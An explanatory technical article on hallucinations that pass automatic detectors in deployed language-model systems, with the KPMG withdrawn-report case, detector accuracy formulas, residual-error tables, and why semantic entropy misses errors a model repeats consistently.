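# Hallucinations that detectors miss in deployed language model systems

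## What is an undetected hallucination, and where can a system catch one?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The text it produces is likely, but it can be false. A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it was given. Companies that build products on these models often add a *detector*, an automatic check that scores or labels output as likely hallucinated. An undetected hallucination is one that passes every check and reaches the reader looking like the rest of the text.

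Such errors can reach published work, as a report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG shows. In October 2025 KPMG published a study of how companies use "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on its own, and in June 2026 it withdrew the study. By then the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their AI use wrongly, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, had checked the study's 45 citations. It found that only five point accurately to a real source, as described in its *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 loosely match a real source but have altered titles or invented parts, and 12 are too vague to trace. About half of the claims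 that rest on these citations appear fake or misattributed. For example, one case study describes the Austrian electricity company Verbund using AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The closest source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a startup, and it mentions no agents, appliances or electric vehicles.

GPTZero, which has a product to sell, inferred the use of AI from the pattern of the errors. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, so the central finding does not depend on GPTZero alone. It is unclear what review KPMG carried out before publication, and GPTZero suspects that nobody compared the citations with their sources. The study stayed public for about eight months, and in that time trade publications repeated its figures and chatbots cited it.

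Checks certainly took place in the case of Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, for which he used AI to organise research and refine language. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that the manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and 26 quotations still did not hold up. Sloppy errors, such as dead links and false document identifiers, were easy to catch, but some of the quotations that read naturally got through. This is one person's account of his own mistake, but in general the errors that survive a check tend to resemble correct text on whatever feature the check examines.

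### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

A statement counts as a hallucination if it is false about the world or if the documents supplied to the model do not support it. A statement can fail one of these tests and pass the other. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) call the first failure a "factuality hallucination" and the second a "faithfulness hallucination".

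*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article that says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary that says the agency rejected it. The summary fails both the truth standard and the source standard. Suppose instead that the summary reports the approval correctly and adds that Merck makes the vaccine, which the article does not mention. The addition is true but fails the source standard. If the article had misprinted the year as 2018, a summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful to its source but false.

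*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into exact rules for question answering, where the source is a short reference answer. Both rules split the model's answer into *claims*, each a single checkable statement. Under the source rule, the answer counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is not supported by the reference. Under the truth rule, lack of support is not enough, and the answer counts as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, is false.

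The standard an operator should use depends on the task. A summary of a contract should include only what the contract contains, so even a true statement from elsewhere is an error. But when someone asks a general question, they want the truth, and a correct extra detail does no harm. A detector built for one task will give misleading results on the other, as the counts below show.

### The path of one answer

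Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the Bank of Canada's current policy rate, and the assistant replies 4.25% when the central bank's latest figure is 5.00%. This example, with illustrative figures, comes from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026).

The system first combines the customer's question with the operator's instructions in a *prompt*, the text the model receives. It then searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to answer from, which is called *retrieval grounding*. The error can enter at this step if the search returns an old notice. It can also enter at the next step, generation, if the model writes an outdated figure from its training data even though the right notice is in the prompt.

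An *inline detector* runs while the model is producing the text, or at any point before the system releases it. It may stop the answer at "4.25%", before the model writes a paragraph of mortgage advice based on that number. A *post-hoc detector* runs on the finished text, so it can consider the whole answer and compare each claim with the documents. A detector that reads a finished answer while the system holds it back is both inline and post-hoc. Many chat products display words as the model writes them, so a post-hoc flag may arrive after the customer has read the figure.

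A system can keep an error from the user only until it releases the answer. After that, the operator can still have staff or software audit a sample of stored conversations. An audit happens too late to keep the user from reading the error, but it can prompt a correction and give the operator some idea of what the earlier checks missed. Commercial systems already place checks at several of these points for other purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can intervene during generation, scans that block some outputs in real time, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. These checks target unsafe content, so their presence is not evidence that the same product checks its facts.

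A flag by itself changes nothing, so the operator also needs a policy for flagged text:

- **Warning.** The system shows the answer with a notice that it may be wrong. The false rate is still on the screen.
- **Withholding.** The system removes the answer. The customer loses the correct answers that the detector flagged by mistake as well.
- **Rewriting.** A model revises the answer, usually with fresh evidence. The revision can repair the error, leave it in place or add a new one.
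- **Referral.** A person checks the answer before or after release, which takes time and depends on that person's own accuracy.

*Residual error* means the errors that remain in what the user receives after all checks and corrections. It depends on this policy as much as on the detector. Under all four policies, a false statement that no detector flags reaches the user unmarked.

### What detectors look at

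Most detectors belong to one of three families. Some use signals from the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or the activity in its internal layers. If a model completes "The Bank of Canada is expected to ... interest rates" with "raise" at 60%, "cut" at 30% and "hold" at 10%, the spread suggests doubt, while a single word at 90% would suggest confidence.

Other detectors compare repeated answers to the same question. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that says a company's second-quarter profit was $3.7 billion when the question is worded one way and $4.1 billion when it is worded another way, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

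The remaining family of detectors compares the answer with evidence, such as retrieved documents or a database. These detectors would flag 4.25% because the central bank's notice gives 5.00%. Many use a *model judge*, a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each unit a detector checks has one of four outcomes. If the unit is hallucinated, the detector either flags it (a true positive) or passes it (a false negative, or miss). If the unit is correct, the detector either flags it (a false positive, or false alarm) or passes it (a true negative).

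Valjakka and colleagues collected 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. A human annotator labelled each answer under the truth standard and found 134 hallucinated and 166 correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the truth standard and once with a prompt describing the source standard. Both prompts included the reference answer, which a detector in a live system usually lacks. The table is derived from the misses and false alarms they report.

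| Outcome | Human label | Judge's decision | Truth prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| True positive | Hallucinated | Flagged | 121 | 133 |
| False negative (miss) | Hallucinated | Passed | 13 | 1 |
| False positive (false alarm) | Correct | Flagged | 20 | 110 |
| True negative | Correct | Passed | 146 | 56 |

*Prevalence* is the share of units that are hallucinated before any check, here 134 of 300, or 44.7%. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated units that the detector flags. With the truth prompt, it is 121 of 134, or 90.3%, so the *miss rate* is 9.7%. *Specificity* is the share of correct units that the detector passes, here 146 of 166, or 88.0%, so the *false alarm rate* is 12.0%. *Precision* is the share of flagged units that are hallucinated, here 121 of 141, or 85.8%.

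The source prompt raises sensitivity to 99.3% but lowers specificity to 33.7%, which means the judge now flags about two thirds of the correct answers. Many of these false alarms come from true details that the short reference does not contain. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such extra material from answers in a separate test, the false alarm rate under the source prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. All these rates also depend on the human labels. A second annotator relabelled 300 of the study's 900 answers, and agreement with the first annotator was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

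A detector's precision depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, even when the detector stays the same. If the judge with the truth prompt kept its sensitivity and specificity in a product where only 5% of answers are hallucinated, its precision would fall from 86% to about 28%, and most of the answers it flagged would be correct.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. The *threshold* is the cut-off score for flagging, and each threshold gives the detector one sensitivity and one specificity. On the same 300 answers, Valjakka and colleagues ran a model that estimates the probability that the reference supports the answer. Flagging every answer with a probability below 0.5 gave 1 miss and 155 false alarms. Flagging only those below 0.01, a threshold chosen with hindsight, gave 32 misses and 62 false alarms. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers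 often report the *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated unit above a random correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but the AUC alone does not give the miss rate at the threshold an operator has set.

### Why the unit matters

The table counts answers, and every number in it would change if it counted tokens, claims or whole conversations instead. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, its error rate is 10% when counting claims and 100% when counting answers. If the error is a single figure, only a few of the answer's tokens are wrong.

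The choice can even reverse a comparison between models. For the OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025)|

 chart of factual errors, OpenAI measured ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled. By claims, its o3 model did slightly better than GPT-4o, with 12.7% incorrect against 12.9%. By responses it did worse: 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gap by claims is small enough to be noise, and the count by responses leaves out minor errors, so more than the unit changed. Length matters as well. An average o3 response held 7.7 correct claims and an average GPT-4o response 6.8, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong.

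A detector's error rates also differ between single claims and whole answers. For example, a detector might flag 90% of false claims and pass 95% of correct ones, with each mistake independent of the others. If an answer contains three false claims and the system deletes only the flagged claims, it removes all three just 73% of the time. If the system instead withholds any answer that contains a flagged claim, it stops that answer more than 99% of the time, but it also withholds about 40% of ten-claim answers that contain no error.

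Refusals should be counted too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to short factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model gives no specific answer. On one such test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%. The error rate per question would therefore be much lower than the error rate per attempted answer for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the two rates would be nearly the same for o4-mini.

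GPTZero states that its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, with a higher false alarm rate that it does not quantify. This sensitivity is for citations, so it does not measure how often the tool catches claims that the cited sources do not support. Of the five KPMG citations that GPTZero judged accurate, only one fully supported the case study attached to it. Two gave partial support and two gave none, including the citation for UBS, which led to a real article that described no agentic system.

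## How many errors remain after a detector of known accuracy?

The number of errors that reach the reader depends on the detector's sensitivity, how often the model is wrong, how often the detector flags correct text, and what the system does with a flag. An operator who knows all four can calculate the number, but a sensitivity figure alone, such as the 99 in 100 that GPTZero quotes for flawed citations, is not enough. Below, p is the prevalence of errors, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity, and the unit is the claim unless otherwise stated.

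### Errors missed and errors released

A share p of the claims a model generates are hallucinated, and the detector passes a share 1 − Se of those. The number of missed errors per claim generated is therefore:

p(1 − Se)

If the system withholds flagged claims, the reader receives the missed errors together with the correct claims that the detector passed. Those correct claims make up (1 − p)Sp of everything the model generated, so the share of released claims that are wrong is:

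p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

The table shows the results of both formulas for 1,000 claims and a detector with 72% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. These rates are roughly those of a probe study described in a later section.

| Per 1,000 claims | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated and flagged | 72 | 7.2 |
| Hallucinated and missed | 28 | 2.8 |
| Correct but flagged | 90 | 99 |
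| Correct and passed | 810 | 891 |
| Precision | 44% | 7% |
| Wrong share of released claims | 3.3% | 0.3% |

At 10% prevalence, withholding flagged claims cuts the share of errors among the claims readers see from 10% to 3.3%. It also removes 90 correct claims, or 1.25 for each error removed. At 1% prevalence, the share of errors falls by a similar proportion, but the system removes almost 14 correct claims for each error. This is because nearly all claims are correct in both cases, so the number of false alarms barely changes while the number of errors falls tenfold. The share of claims flagged also changes little, from 16% to 11%, which is one reason that estimating prevalence from flags requires the precautions described in a later section.

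For very rare errors, the false alarm rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) gives an example from work on rule-breaking content at Pinterest. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. The resulting loss of sensitivity depends on how much the scores of correct and hallucinated claims overlap.

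### Why an AUC does not give a miss rate

The AUC is the usual summary of that overlap and the primary metric in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods. A strong detector can reach about 0.90. The best one in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had token-level AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on four benchmarks.

An AUC covers every threshold at once, so turning it into a miss rate requires an assumption about how the scores spread. The simplest is that both groups of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. The calculation then has three steps:

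1. The distance between the two averages is √2 times the normal score for the AUC. For 0.90 the normal score is 1.28, so hallucinated claims score on average 1.81 standard deviations above correct ones.
2. A 10% false alarm rate puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct claim. That is 0.53 below the average hallucinated claim, and about 70% of hallucinated claims score higher.
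3. A 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average correct claim. That is 0.51 above the average hallucinated claim, and only about 30% of hallucinated claims score higher.

The same detector therefore misses 30% of errors at one threshold and 70% at another. If the spreads differ, the AUC is even less informative. The formula in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* allows for unequal spreads and yields the following sensitivities for three detectors, each with an AUC of 0.90.

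| Spread of hallucinated scores, compared with correct ones | Sensitivity at 10% false alarms | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half as wide | 62% | 4% |
| Equal | 70% | 30% |
| Twice as wide | 79% | 61% |

Real scores sometimes come close to the equal-spread case. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads the hidden layers of small open models, and measured an AUC of 0.693. The normal curves they fitted to its scores had almost equal spreads and predicted an AUC of 0.691. That agreement does not show that the curves fit well at the extremes, where strict thresholds lie. At a threshold of zero, the curves give 56.9% sensitivity with 29.7% false alarms. Precision there is 85%, but only because three quarters of the test answers were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, precision would be about 18%.

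The normal model also shows how many errors a detector can catch if the operator wants at least half of all flags to be right. The detector must then flag hallucinated claims at a rate at least (1 − p)/p times its rate for correct ones, which is 9 times at 10% prevalence and 99 times at 1%. With an AUC of 0.90 and equal spreads, the most sensitive threshold that meets this requirement catches about 63% of errors at 10% prevalence. At 1% prevalence it catches about 10%, so an operator who wants to catch more must accept that most flags will be wrong. Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that an AUC of 0.879 went with a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks.

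A detector with a very low false alarm rate avoids this choice, and such detectors exist for some tasks. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts compare 1,161 peer reviews from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, with the papers under review. The experts found unsupported or incorrect statements in 20 reviews, a prevalence of 1.7%. The team trained a version of the open model Qwen3-32B for the task, and it flagged all 20 along with 252 sound reviews, for a precision of about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, flagged 17 of the 20 and only 3 sound reviews, for a precision of 85%. People wrote these reviews, and their mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a model's. The sensitivities are also rough, since a detector that catches 86% of errors in the long run would still catch every error in a random sample of 20 about 5% of the time.

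### From claims to answers

A low miss count per claim can still affect many answers. If an answer contains n claims and each is wrong and missed independently of the others, the chance that the answer contains at least one missed error is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − Se))ⁿ

If 5% of claims are errors and the detector has 80% sensitivity, it misses errors in 1% of all claims. An answer with 20 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one missed error, compared with a 64% chance of containing an error if there is no detector. For an answer with 50 claims, the chance with the detector is 39%. Reducing the chance to 1% for 20-claim answers would require a sensitivity of about 99%.

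Assuming that missed errors are independent is a strong assumption. An outdated document can make several claims in one answer wrong, and a detector that treats the document as correct will probably miss all of them. The average is still 0.2 missed errors per 20-claim answer, but the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. If missed errors always came in groups of four, only 5% of answers would contain any.

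The calculation assumes that the system deletes only the flagged claims. If it instead withholds every answer that contains a flagged claim, a 10% false alarm rate means that it releases 5.5% of 20-claim answers. About 21% of the released answers still contain an error, so the answers users receive are no more reliable than if the system had deleted single claims. The policy looks much better when measured against all the questions users asked, because the system withholds most answers and only about 1% of questions lead to a released answer with an error.

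### When rewriting adds errors

Instead of withholding a flagged claim, a system can have a model rewrite it. Let c be the chance that a rewrite turns a hallucinated claim into a correct one, and h the chance that it turns a correct claim into a wrong one. The residual error per claim is then:

p(1 − Se) + p·Se·(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)h

The three terms stand for errors the detector missed, errors it flagged but the rewrite did not repair, and correct claims it flagged by mistake and the rewrite damaged. The same formula applies when flagged claims are referred to a person, using that person's chances of repairing an error and of damaging a correct claim. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) derives a similar expression but assumes that repair never introduces new errors. That assumption removes the last term, so specificity no longer affects the number of errors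 left.

Without a detector the error rate is p, so rewriting lowers it only if the repairs outnumber the new errors:

p·Se·c > (1 − p)(1 − Sp)h

In other words, c divided by h must exceed the number of false alarms per correct flag. In the earlier example, that number is 1.25 at 10% prevalence, which is low enough for almost any competent rewriter, and 13.75 at 1% prevalence. The table compares the policies for a rewriter that repairs 60% of the hallucinated claims it receives and damages 5% of the correct ones. Both rates are illustrative, and a later section gives measured harm from rewriting.

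| Policy, per 1,000 claims generated | Wrong claims left at 10% prevalence | Wrong claims left at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| No detector | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Warning on flagged claims | 100 of 1,000, 28 of them unmarked | 10 of 1,000, 2.8 of them unmarked |
| Withholding | 28 of 838 | 2.8 of 894 |
| Rewriting | 61 of 1,000 | 10.6 of 1,000 |

At 1% prevalence, rewriting leaves slightly more errors than doing nothing. Per 1,000 claims, the rewriter repairs 4.3 of the 7.2 errors it receives but damages about 5 of the 99 correct claims it receives. A stricter threshold helps. For a detector with an AUC of 0.90 and equally spread scores for correct and incorrect claims, reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% lowers sensitivity from 70% to 30%, yet the errors left after rewriting fall from 10.7 to 8.7 per 1,000 claims. The best threshold for this rewriter has a false alarm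 rate of about 2% and leaves 8.6 errors.

Some systems discard a flagged answer and generate new ones until one passes. If every question were equally hard, answers that passed on a later attempt would be wrong just as often as those that passed on the first. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) similarly argue that having a model rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. They also found that among programs that passed the same tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often.

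Questions differ in difficulty, however, so regeneration leaves a higher share of wrong answers than withholding does. Suppose the detector from the first table checks whole answers with the same error rates. The model answers 900 easy questions, on which it is wrong 2% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it is wrong 82% of the time. Overall prevalence is again 10%. If the system withholds flagged answers, it releases 838, of which 28 (3.3%) are wrong. If it regenerates them until one passes, and the detector judges each attempt independently, users receive 1,000 answers, of which about 64 (6.4%) are wrong. The error rate is higher because regeneration eventually produces an answer to every hard question, including the many that withholding would leave unanswered, and more than half of the answers to hard questions are wrong.

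### Two detectors

An operator can also add a second detector and flag a claim if either one flags it. An error then gets through only if both miss it. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses, the joint miss rate is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes how medical statisticians use the same correlation for tests done in sequence. If each detector misses 30% of errors and the misses are independent, the pair misses 9%. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5%, so the second detector catches only 35% of the errors the first one missed, although it catches 70% of errors overall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical tests, where the second test is less sensitive among cases the first one missed if the results depend positively on each other.

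Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose two detectors always catch the same 54% of errors, and each independently has a 65% chance of missing any of the other 46%. Each then misses about 30% of all errors. Both miss 0.46 × 0.65², or about 19.4%, compared with 9% if their misses were uncorrelated. Misses can also be negatively correlated. Two detectors that each miss 30% of errors but never miss the same one would together catch every error.

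The second detector also raises false alarms. The table is calculated for 1,000 claims at 10% prevalence, with detectors that each have a 30% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate. In the right-hand columns, the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms.

| Rule | Missed, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
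| One detector | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Flag if either detector flags | 9 | 171 | 19.5 | 130.5 |
| Flag only if both flag | 51 | 9 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

The first detector raises about 1.3 false alarms for each error it catches. The second adds about 4 for each further error caught, whether the two detectors' misses and false alarms are both independent or both correlated. In the worst combination, correlated misses with independent false alarms, that number rises to almost 8. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can require both detectors to agree, but then the pair misses more errors than either one alone. *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses this kind of rule to audit its answers. A sensitive detector with a precision of 36% to 57% flags answers, then OpenAI's GPT-5 checks each flagged answer and keeps only the flags it classifies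 as correct. This second check removes false alarms, but it cannot recover errors the detector never flagged.

Correlation matters more as the number of checks grows. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a case in which half of the candidate answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of the wrong ones, and no check rejects a correct answer. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to spot, so the remaining errors are harder for the next check to catch. If some errors are invisible to every check of the same kind, adding more checks of that kind will not catch them. Both Han and Gutiérrez conclude that the operator then needs a different source of evidence.

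### Sensitivity depends on which errors occur

A detector's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is, so it changes when the mix does. All the formulas treat it as fixed. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human labels on 50 samples of model output about finance. The detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure. If 80% of all errors were overt and 20% were in the size of a figure, sensitivity would be about 90%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 63%. The sample is small, but the two miss rates are so far apart that the mix would matter even if both were somewhat off.

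A new version of a model can make far fewer errors while the number a detector misses barely falls. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 80 overt errors and 20 errors of size, and a new version of the model makes only 8 overt errors but the same 20 errors of size. Prevalence falls from 10% to 2.8%. But the detector was already catching nearly all the overt errors, so the number it misses falls only from 10.2 to 9.4. Its sensitivity drops from 90% to 66%, although the detector is unchanged.

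Some evidence suggests that the mix shifts in this direction as systems improve. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the remaining errors in a retrieval-based system were shifted numerical thresholds and wrong strengths of recommendation, with no invented clinical content. A check that compared numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved text would have caught four of the five errors in one test, so errors that are hard for a general detector may be easy for a specialised one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 models that generate answers with 15 that check them, and reports that errors from stronger generators are harder to detect. Weak models more often make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in advanced mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro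 and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily when they came from Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Mistakes in mathematical reasoning are only indirect evidence about false factual claims.

In medicine, the general problem is called the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. If detectors behave the same way, the 1% column in the first table overstates false alarms and understates misses. With 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, for example, precision would be 11% instead of 7%, but the detector would miss 4 errors per 1,000 claims instead of 2.8.

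Two models that hallucinate equally often can still need separate measurements. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same factual questions several times in *The Detectability Gap*, and separated wrong answers that a model mostly repeated from wrong answers that varied. Detectors that look for disagreement between answers were much worse at catching the repeated ones, which made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of questions.

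## Why do errors the model repeats confidently pass uncertainty checks?

Detectors that compare repeated answers rely on the assumption that a model's guesses will vary when it doesn't know a fact. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) illustrates this with the capital of Canada. A model that hasn't learned the fact may answer Toronto, then Montreal, then Vancouver, while a model that has learned it answers Ottawa every time. An operator can measure this disagreement without documents or reference answers.

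The premise fails when something leads the model to give the same wrong answer on every attempt. The training text may repeat a popular misconception, or the prompt may contain an outdated document. If the search in the earlier banking example returned an old notice, the assistant would probably answer 4.25% ten times out of ten.

### How semantic entropy works

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy*, a widely used measure of this disagreement, in 2023. To compute it, a system does the following:

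1. It puts the same question to the model several times, often ten, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. It groups answers that have the same meaning. One method uses a separate model to test whether two answers imply each other. Another turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors are similar enough.
3. It computes H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

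Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning. The groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are wrong or correct.

At any threshold above zero, the detector misses every hallucination whose samples all fall into a single group. If 40% of hallucinations are like this, its sensitivity cannot exceed 60%. An operator could catch them only by flagging every answer the model gives consistently, including most of the correct ones. Simpler self-consistency checks, such as the share of samples that match the most common answer, have the same limit.

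A model can give ten matching answers without being certain. If it gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten samples contain that answer. With twenty samples the chance falls to 36%, but the sampling takes twice as much compute.

### How often wrong answers agree

Li and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a Wikipedia-based question set with about 10,600 validation examples. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Semantic entropy is also zero when answers differ in wording but share a meaning, so the share of hallucinations it cannot flag is probably higher.

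Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY found much larger shares in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions each, usually with ten samples per question. The share of hallucinated questions whose samples all fell into a single group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA (198 questions) to 99% on Financial Summaries (171 texts).

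Part of this spread comes from the questions, because AmbigQA consists of questions with several acceptable answers. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Answers to such questions vary even when none of them is wrong.

The grouping method probably explains another part. In Financial Summaries, models summarize invented financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures. Pawar and colleagues grouped summaries whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.90, and one wrong figure in a paragraph may barely change the vector. Two summaries that differ on the decisive number can therefore count as the same answer, so the 99% may overstate how often the model repeated one error. On GPT-5.4's summaries, a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.49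 for the standard version, which supports this explanation. On GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, however, the variant reached only 0.47.

Standard semantic entropy did poorly throughout this study, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on the seven datasets. Li and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on three datasets. The studies used different questions and grouping methods, so the difference in AUCs does not show that newer models repeat their errors more often.

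Sampling more randomly is not a general remedy either. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, raising the sampling temperature reduced the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group from 89% to 79%. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the AUC of a classifier that combined semantic entropy with token probabilities rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA.

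### Misconceptions, ignorance and errors despite knowledge

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on these questions with Qwen2-7B, and 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true did little better, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the same self-assessment reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B. The weakness is therefore specific to questions on which the model favours a false answer, and a high AUC on general questions does not rule it out.

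A model can also repeat an error on a question it is able to answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. If all six answers were wrong, it classified the error as ignorance. If all six were correct, it changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate, then asked again and looked for new errors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful responses.

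Under the new prompts, models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times. To check that these errors differed from those made when a model didn't know the answer, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. On one of the two question sets, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of those made without knowing it.

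Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens and by semantic entropy. Depending on the model, question set and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge had high certainty. The threshold for "high" was set to best separate wrong answers from correct ones, so a certainty check at that threshold would pass all of these high-certainty errors. Models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

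In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same factual questions in up to 30 wordings. They separated errors that at least one rewording corrected from errors that persisted in every wording. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the two groups at similar rates, 36% and 34% on average. The similar rates are plausible because a model can be wrong under every wording and still give a different wrong answer each time.

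The researchers then added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know". For most of the uncorrectable errors, the model sometimes gave that answer instead. The errors it asserted under every condition fell from 36% of all wrong responses to 4%. The detectors missed 50% of these remaining errors on average, although the rate varied widely between detectors.

### Must every score based on the model's output miss these errors?

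Suppose a model answers two questions, one correctly and one incorrectly, and gives each answer a probability of 97%. If the remaining 3% is spread in the same way for both, any score computed from these probabilities will also be the same, because the calculation doesn't include whether the answer is correct. To tell the two answers apart, a detector needs information from another source, such as a document or another model.

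Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives a formal version that compares a model M with a stronger model O, called the oracle. For each possible next token, let δ be the log of M's probability minus the log of O's. Averaged over the tokens M might produce, the squared gap splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL(M‖O)² + Var[δ]

KL(M‖O) is the average gap between the two models, and Var[δ] is how much the gap varies from token to token. The entropy of M's own probabilities appears only in the KL term. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors which use only M's probabilities cannot measure the variance term, so they are ineffective against the errors it causes.

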